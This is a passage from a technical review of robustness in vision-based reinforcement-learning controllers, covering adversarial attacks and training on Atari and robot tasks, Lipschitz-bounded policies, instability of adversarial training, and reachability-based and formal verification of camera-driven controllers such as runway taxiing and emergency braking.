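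For some of these agents, the bounds also guarantee the closed-loop result in the test games. In Pong and Freeway, the bounds guaranteed that no permitted alteration could change any action during those games. The same actions lead to the same screens, so no adversary with this budget could have changed the score, whatever its aim. In RoadRunner, a fourth game, the guarantee covered only 47.5% of actions, and a single changed action can lead to screens that the test never reached.

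Attacks on long-run performance can be far stronger than attacks on single actions. Zhang and colleagues showed this with simulated walking machines, whose controllers read joint measurements instead of images. One attack altered the readings to change the current action as much as possible. The other learned to estimate the long-run value of each action, then altered the readings so that the controller chose an action with a low value. On a two-legged walker, the standard controller scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,469 under the first attack and 914 under the second. Testing with only the first attack would have made this controller look robust. The Atari scores come from attacks on single actions, so any that aren't backed by a proof may be too high.

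With a similar penalty on changes in action, the walker scored between 4,487 and 4,912 without an attack and at least 2,076 under the strongest one. A simulated humanoid's score without an attack rose from 5,271 to as much as 6,624. Plain adversarial training left the humanoid at 234 or less. Such a penalty therefore need not harm performance without an attack, at least when the input is a list of measurements.

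The follow-up *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) replaced the one-step attack in training with a second agent that learns by reinforcement learning to lower the first agent's return. The two agents train in alternation. This makes the attack target the whole run, but training can become unstable, for reasons that are clear in linear systems.

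### Natural changes to the picture

An agent that resists tiny worst-case changes may still fail when the screen becomes slightly brighter. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this with changes that need no knowledge of the agent. She first applied them to standard agents in five Atari games: BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. They often did as much harm as an optimised attack. In JamesBond, the agent lost 45% of its attainable score under the attack and 91% under a change in brightness and contrast.

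She then compared standard agents with agents trained by SA-DQN and RADIAL in BankHeist and Pong. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses interval bounds to find the range of values that an attack can give each action. It penalises overlap between these ranges, and weights the penalty more heavily for pairs of actions whose values differ more. The table shows how much of the attainable score the agents lost in BankHeist.

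| Change | Standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast (colour values × 1.2, plus 40) | 97.1% | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| Compression artefacts | 98.4% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Perspective (corners move by at most 1 pixel) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur over 5 by 5 pixels | 98.3% | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| Rotation by 1.4° | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Shift by 1 pixel in each direction | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |

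These results don't show that adversarial training makes agents more fragile. Nearly every agent collapsed, so a difference in fragility would not show, and SA-DQN did better in the one clear exception. Pong was similar, with losses of at least 80% for every agent under every change. Korkmaz notes that she reused the settings from her tests of standard agents without tuning them against the adversarially trained ones.

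Her claim that standard agents are more robust rests mainly on a second experiment, in which she varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Adding between 3.1 and 20 colour steps to every pixel made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but hardly affected the standard agent. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of one colour step for SA-DQN, so the training gave no guarantee against a shift of 3.1 steps. But that shift is only about 1% of the colour scale, and a passing cloud changes many real scenes by more.

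Korkmaz explains the result in terms of spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, and an agent trained to resist them may become more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. This explanation fits SA-DQN's resistance to blur, which removes fine detail that the agent presumably no longer uses. It fits the results for compression artefacts less well, because these also remove fine detail, but the adversarially trained agents tolerated them less in the second experiment.

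In the VISTA driving tests, training at ε = 1 raised the crash rate in autumn from 2% to 33%. Together with the results above, this makes sensitivity to unfamiliar conditions the best-supported hidden drawback of small-budget training on images. The two studies used different networks, tasks and training methods, and both tested in closed loop, but neither shows that the drawback is unavoidable. A developer could include brightness changes in training, though Jin and colleagues' surgical policy was trained with such changes and still failed all ten trials under them.

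### Distorted action values

An agent can choose good actions and still misestimate the values of the actions it doesn't choose. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions*, found that adversarially trained agents estimate the values of non-optimal actions less accurately than standard agents do.

SA-DQN's penalty is a plausible reason. Suppose two actions have true values of 5.0 and 4.9 and the margin c is 0.5. Accurate values incur a penalty, which the network can avoid by lowering its estimate for the second action to 4.5. The ordinary loss corrects values only for actions the agent took, so it may do little to correct a false value for an action the agent rarely tries.

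The distortion is harmless as long as the agent always takes its preferred action. It could matter in a system like the driving agents whose safety rules discard some of the network's commands. If a rule forbids the preferred action as unsafe and the system takes the action ranked next by value, a false ranking could lead to a bad choice.

### Policies with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Instead of training against attacks, a designer can choose a network that cannot react strongly to small changes. A network f has a Lipschitz bound Γ if, for any two inputs,

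$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2 \le \Gamma\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

The limit holds for every input, including images far from the training data. But it also restricts how strongly the controller can respond to real movement. In the scalar loop, a controller that is given the true distance x and commands −kx has a Lipschitz bound of k. The machine returns to the line only if k is above 0.1, so training cannot produce a working controller if the limit Γ is below 0.1.

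Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, found such a limit in experiments. Their first task was to swing up a simulated pendulum and hold it upright, with its angle and speed as inputs. A policy with Γ = 4 scored −157, close to the −153 of an unconstrained one. It also kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of 0.1 s or a small attack, either of which made the unconstrained policy fail. They optimised the attack through the simulator to lower the reward over 50 time steps, not just to disrupt the current action. With Γ = 3, performance fell, probably because good control of this pendulum requires abrupt changes in torque.

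The second task was Pong, played from screen images. Because the researchers could not differentiate through the game, the attacks only maximized the change in the policy's output on each frame. The table lists some of the results, with each row averaged over four trained networks. The last two columns give the smallest attack that made the agent lose, measured by its Euclidean length and by its largest change to any pixel.

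| Policy | Bound Γ | Score without attack | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | already loses | already loses |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 17.5 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | above 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich layers | 20 | 20.2 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
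| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

Spectral normalisation, the usual method, scales each layer so that it cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. The bound for the whole network is the product of the layers' worst cases, but there may be no pair of inputs that produces them all. With a limit of Γ = 10, the strongest response that Barbara and colleagues could find was 2.78, so the network was much less sensitive than the limit allowed, and it lost nearly every point. Sandwich layers, which bound the layers in combination, reached 6.90 under the same limit and played almost as well as the unconstrained network. As with interval bounds on the carrier robot, much of the loss in performance came from a loose bound rather than from robustness itself.

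With Γ = 10, the sandwich policy lost about half a point and withstood per-pixel attacks more than five times as large. This is a better trade-off than most adversarial training of vision-based controllers has achieved, but Pong is a simple game with a clear picture. Barbara and colleagues did not compare their policies with adversarially trained agents, test natural image changes such as rotation, or use a physical robot.

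### Image changes that raise control cost

Many robots combine a vision network with model-predictive control (MPC). A planner uses a model of the robot to find the sequence of commands with the best expected performance over the next several steps. The robot carries out the first command, then the planner repeats the search. The harm from a vision error therefore depends on how the planner uses the network's estimate.

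Agarwal and Chinchali (2023), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, build this dependence into the attack. They use a planner through which a computer can calculate derivatives. If x is the image, ŝ the network's estimate, u the planned commands and J the resulting cost, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial \hat s}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat s}{\partial x}$$

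From left to right, the factors measure how the cost depends on the commands, the commands on the estimate, and the estimate on the image. An attack on the vision network alone uses only the last factor.

Suppose a robot is passing through a doorway, and estimation errors raise its control cost by 100x² + 0.5y², where x is the sideways error and y is the forward error, both in metres. One image change shifts the position estimate forward by 50 cm, and another shifts it sideways by 5 cm. An attack that maximises the vision error would use the first, which raises the control cost by 0.125. An attack that maximises control cost would use the second, which raises it by 0.25 even though the error is a tenth as large. Training on the first image would use some of the network's capacity to correct the less harmful error.

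In this example the cost rises with the square of the error, so its gradient is zero when the estimate is exactly right, and a gradient search starting there would not move. Starting from a slightly altered image, as PGD does with its random start, avoids the problem.

Agarwal and Chinchali retrained vision models on the scenarios they generated and tested them on navigation, object handling in the simulator RoboSuite, and control of an autonomous aircraft. The retrained models improved control performance on unfamiliar scenarios by up to 36.2% compared with standard task-agnostic augmentation. Such augmentation adds random image transformations, or adversarial examples that target only the vision model, without accounting for how the planner uses the model's estimate.

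The comparison supports choosing training images by their effect on control, an idea also used in retraining on failures found by reachability analysis. But 36.2% is the best result, not the average, and it is an improvement over another form of augmentation on unfamiliar scenes. It doesn't measure how much retraining reduces performance on familiar ones. The method also needs a planner with useful derivatives. A rule that switches a robot on or off has none, because a small change in the estimate usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one.

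### Neural Lyapunov control with an adversary

Another approach trains for stability directly. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V always falls as the machine moves, the machine approaches the target. For the scalar loop with perfect perception, V = x² works because the distance to the target halves at each step, so V falls to a quarter of its previous value.

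Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, train one network as the controller and another as V. They minimise the average, over sampled states, of

$$\max(0,-V(x)) + \max(0,\dot V(x)) + V(0)^2$$

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes. Each term penalises a violation of one condition. Meanwhile, an adversary learns by reinforcement learning to keep the machine away from its target over a whole run. It varies physical quantities such as the mass, the length of a pole or gravity. The two train in alternation, and a separate search adds states that violate the conditions to the training data.

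The method works on two to four state variables, such as angles and speeds, not images. Its adversary changes the machine but not the measurements, so training prepares the controller for changes such as a heavier load but not for misleading images. In four simulated balancing and tracking tasks, the controller reached its target faster than every alternative, and it was the only one to stabilise a two-joint pendulum under the worst disturbances. Those disturbances came from the adversary it had trained against, which gave it an advantage. The controller also did well under random disturbances larger than those in training.

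Wei and colleagues say the result has a theoretical guarantee of stability. The guarantee requires the Lyapunov conditions to hold at every state, but training enforces them only at sampled states, and a search that finds no violations rules them out only if it covers every state. When the machine's equations are unknown, the conditions also depend on a learned model of the machine. Wei and colleagues had to limit the adversary's range because a stronger adversary can make training unstable or leave the machine with no stable equilibrium.

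### How an adversary can destabilise training

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a controller and an adversary in alternation. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied it on linear systems with quadratic costs, the simplest setting in robust control. They observed that even there, greedily alternating the two sides' updates can easily destabilise the system.

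The scalar loop shows how this can happen. As in the earlier analysis of robust controllers, the controller commands u = −Kx and incurs a penalty of x² + u² at each step. The adversary adds a push δ and incurs a penalty of γ²δ², where γ² is the penalty weight, not the discount factor. At γ² = 3, the best robust controller has K = 0.95, and the adversary's damage stays finite for any K between about 0.86 and 1.20.

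Training, however, might start from the ordinary optimal controller, K = 0.70. If the adversary pushes by 0.6x, the deviation x stays constant, since 1.1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 1. The controller's cost is then 1.49x² per step and the adversary's penalty is 1.08x², so the adversary gains 0.41x² per step indefinitely. With a slightly stronger push, both the deviation and the gain grow without limit.

If the controller now minimises its cost against the 0.6x push, K rises to 1.30. This is too high, because a push of 0.8x in the other direction makes the machine jump from side to side without settling. The adversary's penalty for that push is 1.92x², less than the controller's cost of 2.69x². The best controller against this new push has K = 0.15, and without an adversary it shrinks the deviation by only 5% a step, compared with 60% for the original. After four greedy updates, two by each side, the controller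 is worse than the original, although training jumped past a good robust one at an intermediate value of K.

A safer procedure lets the adversary find its best attack before each small change to the controller. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this double-loop procedure, which can guarantee convergence and stability for these linear problems. In the scalar example, the procedure would have to start with K between 0.86 and 1.20, because at 0.70 the adversary has no best attack. The engineer therefore needs a fairly robust controller before adversarial training begins.

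Machines that are hard to stabilise make the imbalance worse. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that for these machines a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. A powerful adversary also biases the training data. A walking robot that falls within a second of every start collects thousands of examples of falling and almost none of walking. This may partly explain why plain adversarial training ruined the simulated humanoid's controller, and why Shi and colleagues attacked their walking robot in only 5% of cases.

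Good performance under ordinary conditions doesn't show that such training has worked. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), a controller trained with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) did well under the original dynamics but diverged under adversarial ones in the general test settings. Policies with provable robustness stayed stable under both throughout training.

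Researchers still treat the problem as open. *UACER* (2025) describes the instability as inherent to the framework, not just a feature of complex tasks. It lists several remedies, including a curriculum that gradually strengthens the adversary, and proposes averaging over several value estimates to steady the learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites convergence problems and the lack of any explicit treatment of rare catastrophic outcomes as motivations for current work. Strengthening the adversary gradually would help in the scalar loop. The ordinary controller, with K = 0.70, already keeps the damage finite at γ² = 10, and an engineer could lower γ² in small steps while K rises towards 0.95. Nobody can calculate the safe range of K in advance for a controller that works from images, so the practical check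 is to test the controller after each increase in the adversary's strength, both without an adversary and against a newly trained one.

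## Formal verification of the closed loop

Formal verification aims to prove that a controller operates safely from every starting state in a given range, whereas testing covers only the runs that someone tried. Such proofs exist for camera-based controllers on simple machines with very small images, and they apply to a model of the camera rather than to the camera itself.

### Three properties that a proof can establish

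A proof can concern a single image, a set of inputs or whole runs:

- *Local robustness* means that no permitted change to an image alters the output by more than a stated amount.
- *Output safety* means that the network never gives a forbidden output on a specified set of inputs. The carrier robot's certified LiDAR network had this property.
- *Closed-loop safety* means that no run from a specified set of starting states reaches an unsafe state.

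A network can satisfy both local robustness and output safety and still cause a collision. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 42 m ahead. If its network correctly brakes at 5 m/s², the car stops after 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, with 2 m to spare. Suppose the network is locally robust, in that no permitted image change can alter the braking command by more than 0.5 m/s², and its output is safe, in that it never brakes at less than 4 m/s² when a vehicle is within 50 m. Image changes that hold braking at 4.5 m/s² violate neither property, but the car then needs about 44.4 m to stop and hits the vehicle.

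An attacker who lowers every command to 4.5 m/s² violates neither guarantee. But the car then needs 44.4 m to stop, so it hits the vehicle at 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h. If the network issues 20 commands per second, each weakened command leaves the car only 2.5 cm/s faster than it should be, but these differences add up over 68 commands and cause the collision.

Closed-loop safety doesn't require local robustness either. If a tiny change to an image can reverse the network's command, but only in states the car never reaches, every run may still be safe.

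### The missing camera model

To prove closed-loop safety, a verifier needs the set of images the network could receive in each state. A few equations can describe how a car moves, but none gives its camera image, which depends on the weather, the light and every object in view as well as the car's state. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of all images with a car 5 m ahead. A person understands this description, but it doesn't define a set of pixel values that a verifier could check.

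If the scene is simple and fully known, geometry can supply the missing equation from state to image. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a post 2 m to the side and 20 m ahead appears 500 × 2/20 = 50 pixels from the centre of the image. If the distance is anywhere from 19 to 21 m, the post appears between 47.6 and 52.6 pixels from the centre, so a range of distances gives a range of images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) is a recent example of this approach. Geometric models suit runways and marked lanes, but Cai and colleagues note that these models don't apply to complex scenes, where someone would have to describe the shape and colour of everything the camera might see.

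The alternatives are to sample images from a simulator or to train a second network that generates an image for each state. Sampling works with large, realistic images but gives no proof. A generator makes a proof possible, but only for the images it can produce.

### Backward reachable tubes from simulator images

A backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which the closed loop reaches an unsafe state within a given time. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) approximates this set from simulator images.

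The main example is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a fixed formula converts both estimates into a turning rate. The state x consists of p, θ and the position along the runway. The aircraft is unsafe when it is 10 m or more from the centreline, so its safety margin is l(x) = 10 − |p|.

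The value function V is the smallest margin between the current time t and the end of the period, T:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

For example, an aircraft 9 m from the centreline has a margin of 1 m. If the controller lets it drift to 9.7 m before it turns back, V is 0.3. If it drifts to 10.2 m, V is −0.2, although the aircraft is still on the runway now. The tube contains every state where V is zero or negative.

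Calculating V separately for each state would require a full simulated run from each one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this by working backwards from time T, when V equals l. If f(x, π(x)) is the aircraft's motion under its controller π, then V satisfies

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x)\big),\;\; l(x) - V(x,t)\Big\} = 0$$

As long as the smallest margin lies in the future, V stays constant along the aircraft's path and the left term is zero. If the margin is smallest now, V equals l and the right term is zero. (The 2022 paper swaps the sine and cosine in the aircraft's equations of motion. The sideways speed should be 5 sin θ.)

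The computation has four steps:

1. Place a grid over the states, with 101 values for each of the three variables, or about a million points.
2. Render the simulator's image at each point, run the network on it and record the resulting command.
3. Set V = l at time T and use the recorded commands to calculate V backwards in small time steps.
4. Collect the points where V is at most zero, and inspect their images for possible causes of failure.

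The analysis took about 6.5 hours because each image is rendered only once. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would take 67.5 days. They cite 100,000 runs at 6 seconds each, which would take only 7 days, but the 67.5-day estimate is consistent with one run from each of the million grid points.

### Failures on the runway and indoors

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for an aircraft with perfect perception. It was smaller, and the states that appear only in the real controller's tube are failures caused by the vision network. Many of these states were near the edges of the runway, where an aircraft facing outward sees little of it. The real controller's tube was larger on the right side than on the left because the camera on the right wing has a poorer view from there.

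At 110 m along the runway, the network misidentified a side marking as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch. It also taxied correctly from the same state at night, because the marking was too dark for the network to misidentify. At 190 m, however, some starting states were safe in the morning but unsafe at night, when the network couldn't detect the centreline well.

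Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking. At 6 seconds per run, that is less than 15 minutes, much faster than computing the tube. But a random search doesn't show how large the dangerous region is, or whether other failures remain.

The second case was a wheeled robot that drives through an office to a goal. A 50-layer network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and picks the next point to drive to, and a planner computes the motion. With five state variables, the grid had 24 million points and the analysis took 6.5 days. The robot clipped a table corner and chair legs, tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it, and drove into a glass door with the floor visible behind it. It also drove into one wall, but after the researchers recoloured that wall to match another, the network chose a sensible point on the floor.

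The equation for V would give the exact tube if the controller's command were known in every state, but the command is known only at grid points, which on the runway are 22 cm, 1.5 m and 0.56° apart. The analysis could therefore miss a marking that misleads the network only between these points. The simulator also shows each place under only one set of conditions at a time. For both reasons, states outside the computed tube are not proven safe. Failures inside it are more certain because a simulated run from the same state can confirm them.

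### Neural reachable tubes and a failure monitor

Every condition added to the grid, such as the time of day, multiplies the number of points. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) therefore train a neural network to approximate V from the aircraft's state, the elapsed time, the time of day and the cloud cover. Training penalises violations of the equation for V at about a million sampled states. The states where the learned V is at most zero form a neural reachable tube.

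Learning V took 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid, so it saved only four hours at this size. It also adds a new source of error, because a small average violation of the equation doesn't limit how wrong the learned V can be in any particular state.

The researchers used the tubes to train a failure monitor, a network that looks at a single camera image and estimates the probability that the aircraft is heading for a failure. Its 240,000 training images came from three runways in the morning and at night, with the label "unsafe" for every image from a state inside a tube. They then chose the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works here as follows:

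1. Set aside unsafe images that the monitor has not trained on.
2. Record the failure probability that the monitor gives each of them.
3. Set the threshold low enough to raise an alarm for at least 99.5% of them, with a small correction for the size of the sample.

If new unsafe images are statistically similar to this sample, the monitor will detect at least 99.5% of them on average. The resulting threshold was very cautious, and the monitor raised an alarm for any image with an estimated failure probability of 1.9% or more.

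In tests on evening images from the three training runways and two new ones, the monitor detected 99.2% of unsafe images on average, compared with 98.0% at the usual threshold of 50%. However, its accuracy across all images fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. On one of the new runways, it detected 99.9% of unsafe images but its accuracy was only 70–72%, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms.

The guarantee didn't apply to these tests, because the sample used to set the threshold contained no evening images and none from the new runways. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this. The guarantee also doesn't cover failures that the learned tube misses, because an image counts as unsafe only if the tube contains its state.

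### Fallback and retraining

In one version of the system, every alarm lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s until the monitor classifies an image as safe. This fallback reduced the volume of the tube by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83% of the states considered, but it may only have postponed some of the failures. At the reported rate of 25 images per second, continuous alarms slow the aircraft from 5 to 2.5 m/s in 10 seconds, the period that the original tubes cover. In that time the aircraft travels 37.5 m instead of 50 m, and it may leave the runway later.

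The researchers also retrained the vision network. They added images from inside the tube of one runway to the original training data, labelled with the true position and heading, and repeated them often enough to affect training. The tube shrank by 20%, and the prediction error on another runway fell by 10%. But on that second runway, the retrained network failed from some states the original had handled safely.

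This retraining improved ordinary performance and safety together, which adversarial training of vision networks has rarely done. Unlike adversarial training, it used unaltered images, chosen because they precede a closed-loop failure. The improvement came from a single round of retraining on one task, without adversarial attacks on the images.

Choosing images this way matters because prediction error did not reliably indicate failure. When Chakraborty and colleagues labelled images unsafe based on the size of the network's error, they flagged states from which the aircraft recovered and missed states where a small error eventually took it off the runway. Changing the error threshold didn't fix this.

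### A generated runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to obtain a proof for the same taxiing task. They trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between these two networks, not to adversarial training of the controller.

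The generator takes the aircraft's position, heading and two noise values, and produces a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues simplified it to four hidden layers of 256 units and connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four numbers as input instead of 128 pixel values, which makes it small enough for existing verification tools.

The method divides the states into 128 × 128 cells, each covering 17 cm of position and about half a degree of heading. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering command over all states in the cell and all permitted noise values. The equations of motion then give a range of possible next states, and every cell that overlaps this range counts as reachable. The method marks all cells outside the runway, then repeatedly marks any cell that can reach a marked one until there are no more to mark, which proves that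 the remaining cells are safe.

The proof covers every position on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edges and point outward. A forward calculation showed that an aircraft starting within 10 m of the centreline, with a heading within 10°, would settle near the centre within 16 seconds.

These results seem to contradict the failure at the runway marking, which Chakraborty and Bansal found on the same runway with what appears to be the same vision network. Both results can be correct, probably because the generator learned from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway, so it never had to produce an image of the misleading marking at about 110 m.

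### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues applied the approach to a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. They divided the ranges of starting distance (0 to 60 m) and speed (0 to 30 m/s) into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. A GAN generates 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images, and the controller acts 20 times per second.

A method that rounds the possible states up to whole cells after every step fails here. A car about 60 m from the obstacle that moves at no more than 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm in one step, but this can take it across the border into the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The method then counts every position in that cell as possible, including the far end. After 100 steps, the calculated range of positions reaches the obstacle, although the car can't have moved more than 1.5 m.

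Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one large network, so that rounding happened only every few steps. They did not prove any cells safe with one step, but proved 384 safe with two and 2,669 with three. With more steps, the network was too large to verify in practice.

Reducing the control rate to 10 commands per second also made the proof easier. The share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, while the number of cells with a known collision rose by 1.7%. As with the certified LiDAR network, the easiest controller to verify did not perform best.

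In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, completed the proof for the grey images and extended the method to colour. Their colour generator has only 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. Instead of noise values, it takes the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so a proof covers a known range of lighting. Their procedure runs the following analyses until one of them settles a cell:

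- *Sampling* simulates thousands of runs and marks the cell unsafe if any of them ends in a collision.
- *Forward analysis* bounds the images, commands and next states at each step until the car has certainly stopped, and splits cells where the bounds are too loose.
- *Symbolic analysis* bounds several steps at once, similar to the joined networks of Cai and colleagues.
- *Backward analysis* starts from the collision and calculates which earlier states could lead to it. If the forward bounds contain none of these states, the cell is safe.

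| Images and verifier | Proven safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Backward analysis produced most of the improvement, proving 3,774 of the grey cells and 4,216 of the colour cells safe. Symbolic analysis settled only three cells. Nearly all the undecided colour cells were still unprocessed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

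Most of the collisions are unavoidable. The benchmark's equations limit braking to 7.93 m/s², which is too weak to prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting states. The share of cells with a collision, 35%, is therefore close to the minimum for any controller.

The colour result applies to a small vision network with 98,000 parameters. Akinwande and colleagues gave each of three networks 10 GPU-hours and proved 120 cells safe for this one, but only 10 for the benchmark's original network, an attention-based design with 1.73 million parameters. The original network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the small one. Both networks are far smaller than a vision-language-action model.

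### Tighter bounds and faithful images

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random inputs from the image generator. The generator then produces exactly one image for each state, so the verifier has a much smaller set of images to cover. On four simulated tasks, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, a proof then covers only one version of each scene, without changes in light or weather.

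The choice of bounding method also affects computation time and precision. On a braking task over 20 steps, interval bound propagation took 0.13 seconds per set of starting states but left the safety margin uncertain by almost 2 m. A method based on linear bounds took 1.9 seconds and reduced the uncertainty to 0.62 m, while the tightest method took 149 seconds and reduced it to 0.21 m. Since a full analysis needs thousands of such calculations, Geng and colleagues chose the linear bounds.

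They also changed the method to split each cell it cannot settle along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions during a simulated run. For a pole on a cart with four state variables, this reduced the undecided share of starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same 800 seconds.

None of these improvements proves that the generated images match the real ones. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their images resembled unseen frames from a driving simulator, but they state that there is no formal guarantee that the generator's images match the camera's. Their proof allows the sun to jump to any height at every step, which is a harder condition than real driving, but it doesn't cover rain or an unfamiliar street.

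A statistical bound could supply part of the missing connection. Suppose an engineer compares the controller's commands on real and generated images in 3,000 randomly chosen states and never finds a difference above some limit. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the difference exceeds the limit in at most 0.1% of states. But a braking run can last 238 steps, so if runs visit states in the same proportions as the sample, up to 24% of runs could still include a state where the difference exceeds the limit. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) proposes a framework for training and verifying such controllers with partly probabilistic safety guarantees.

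### Certified training for stability

An engineer can train a controller so that a proof succeeds, instead of verifying it after it is finished. A stability proof must show that a Lyapunov function decreases at every state in a region, not just at sampled ones, so certified training uses bounds that cover the whole region.

With perfect perception, the distance x in the scalar loop halves at every step. To prove that V = x² falls for all distances from 0.5 to 1 m, interval arithmetic compares the largest possible next value of V, 0.5² = 0.25, with the smallest possible current value, also 0.25. Because the two are equal, the comparison doesn't prove that V falls. Splitting the range at 0.75 m makes the proof succeed. In the outer half, V falls from at least 0.56 to at most 0.25, and in the inner half from at least 0.25 to at most 0.141.

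Splitting regions until the bounds are tight enough is called branch and bound. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses it during training, so that the controller and its Lyapunov function can be adjusted where a proof still fails. For a camera controller, the next state also depends on the camera image, so certified training would still need a model of the images or a bound on the perception error, such as the one the contraction condition provides.

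### Does adversarial training make verification easier?

None of the closed-loop verification studies described here reports using an adversarially trained image controller, so they leave this question open. The closest result is the guarantee for SA-DQN in Pong and Freeway, which covers only the games played, not every possible starting position.

Either answer is plausible. A verifier can compute tighter bounds for a network that reacts less to small image changes, and certified training optimises such bounds directly. But as with the lane marking, moving across one 60 cm cell of the braking benchmark can change pixels by far more than the training budget, so these bounds may be of little use there. If adversarial training also weakened the network's response to distance, more starting states would lead to a collision, and no verifier could prove those safe.

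Researchers could adapt the comparison of three vision networks by Akinwande and colleagues to test directly how adversarial training affects verification. They would train two networks of the same size, one in the standard way and one adversarially, and count the cells they can prove safe for each in the same computing time. They would also need to count the cells with collisions, to distinguish a controller that is hard to verify from one that is unsafe.
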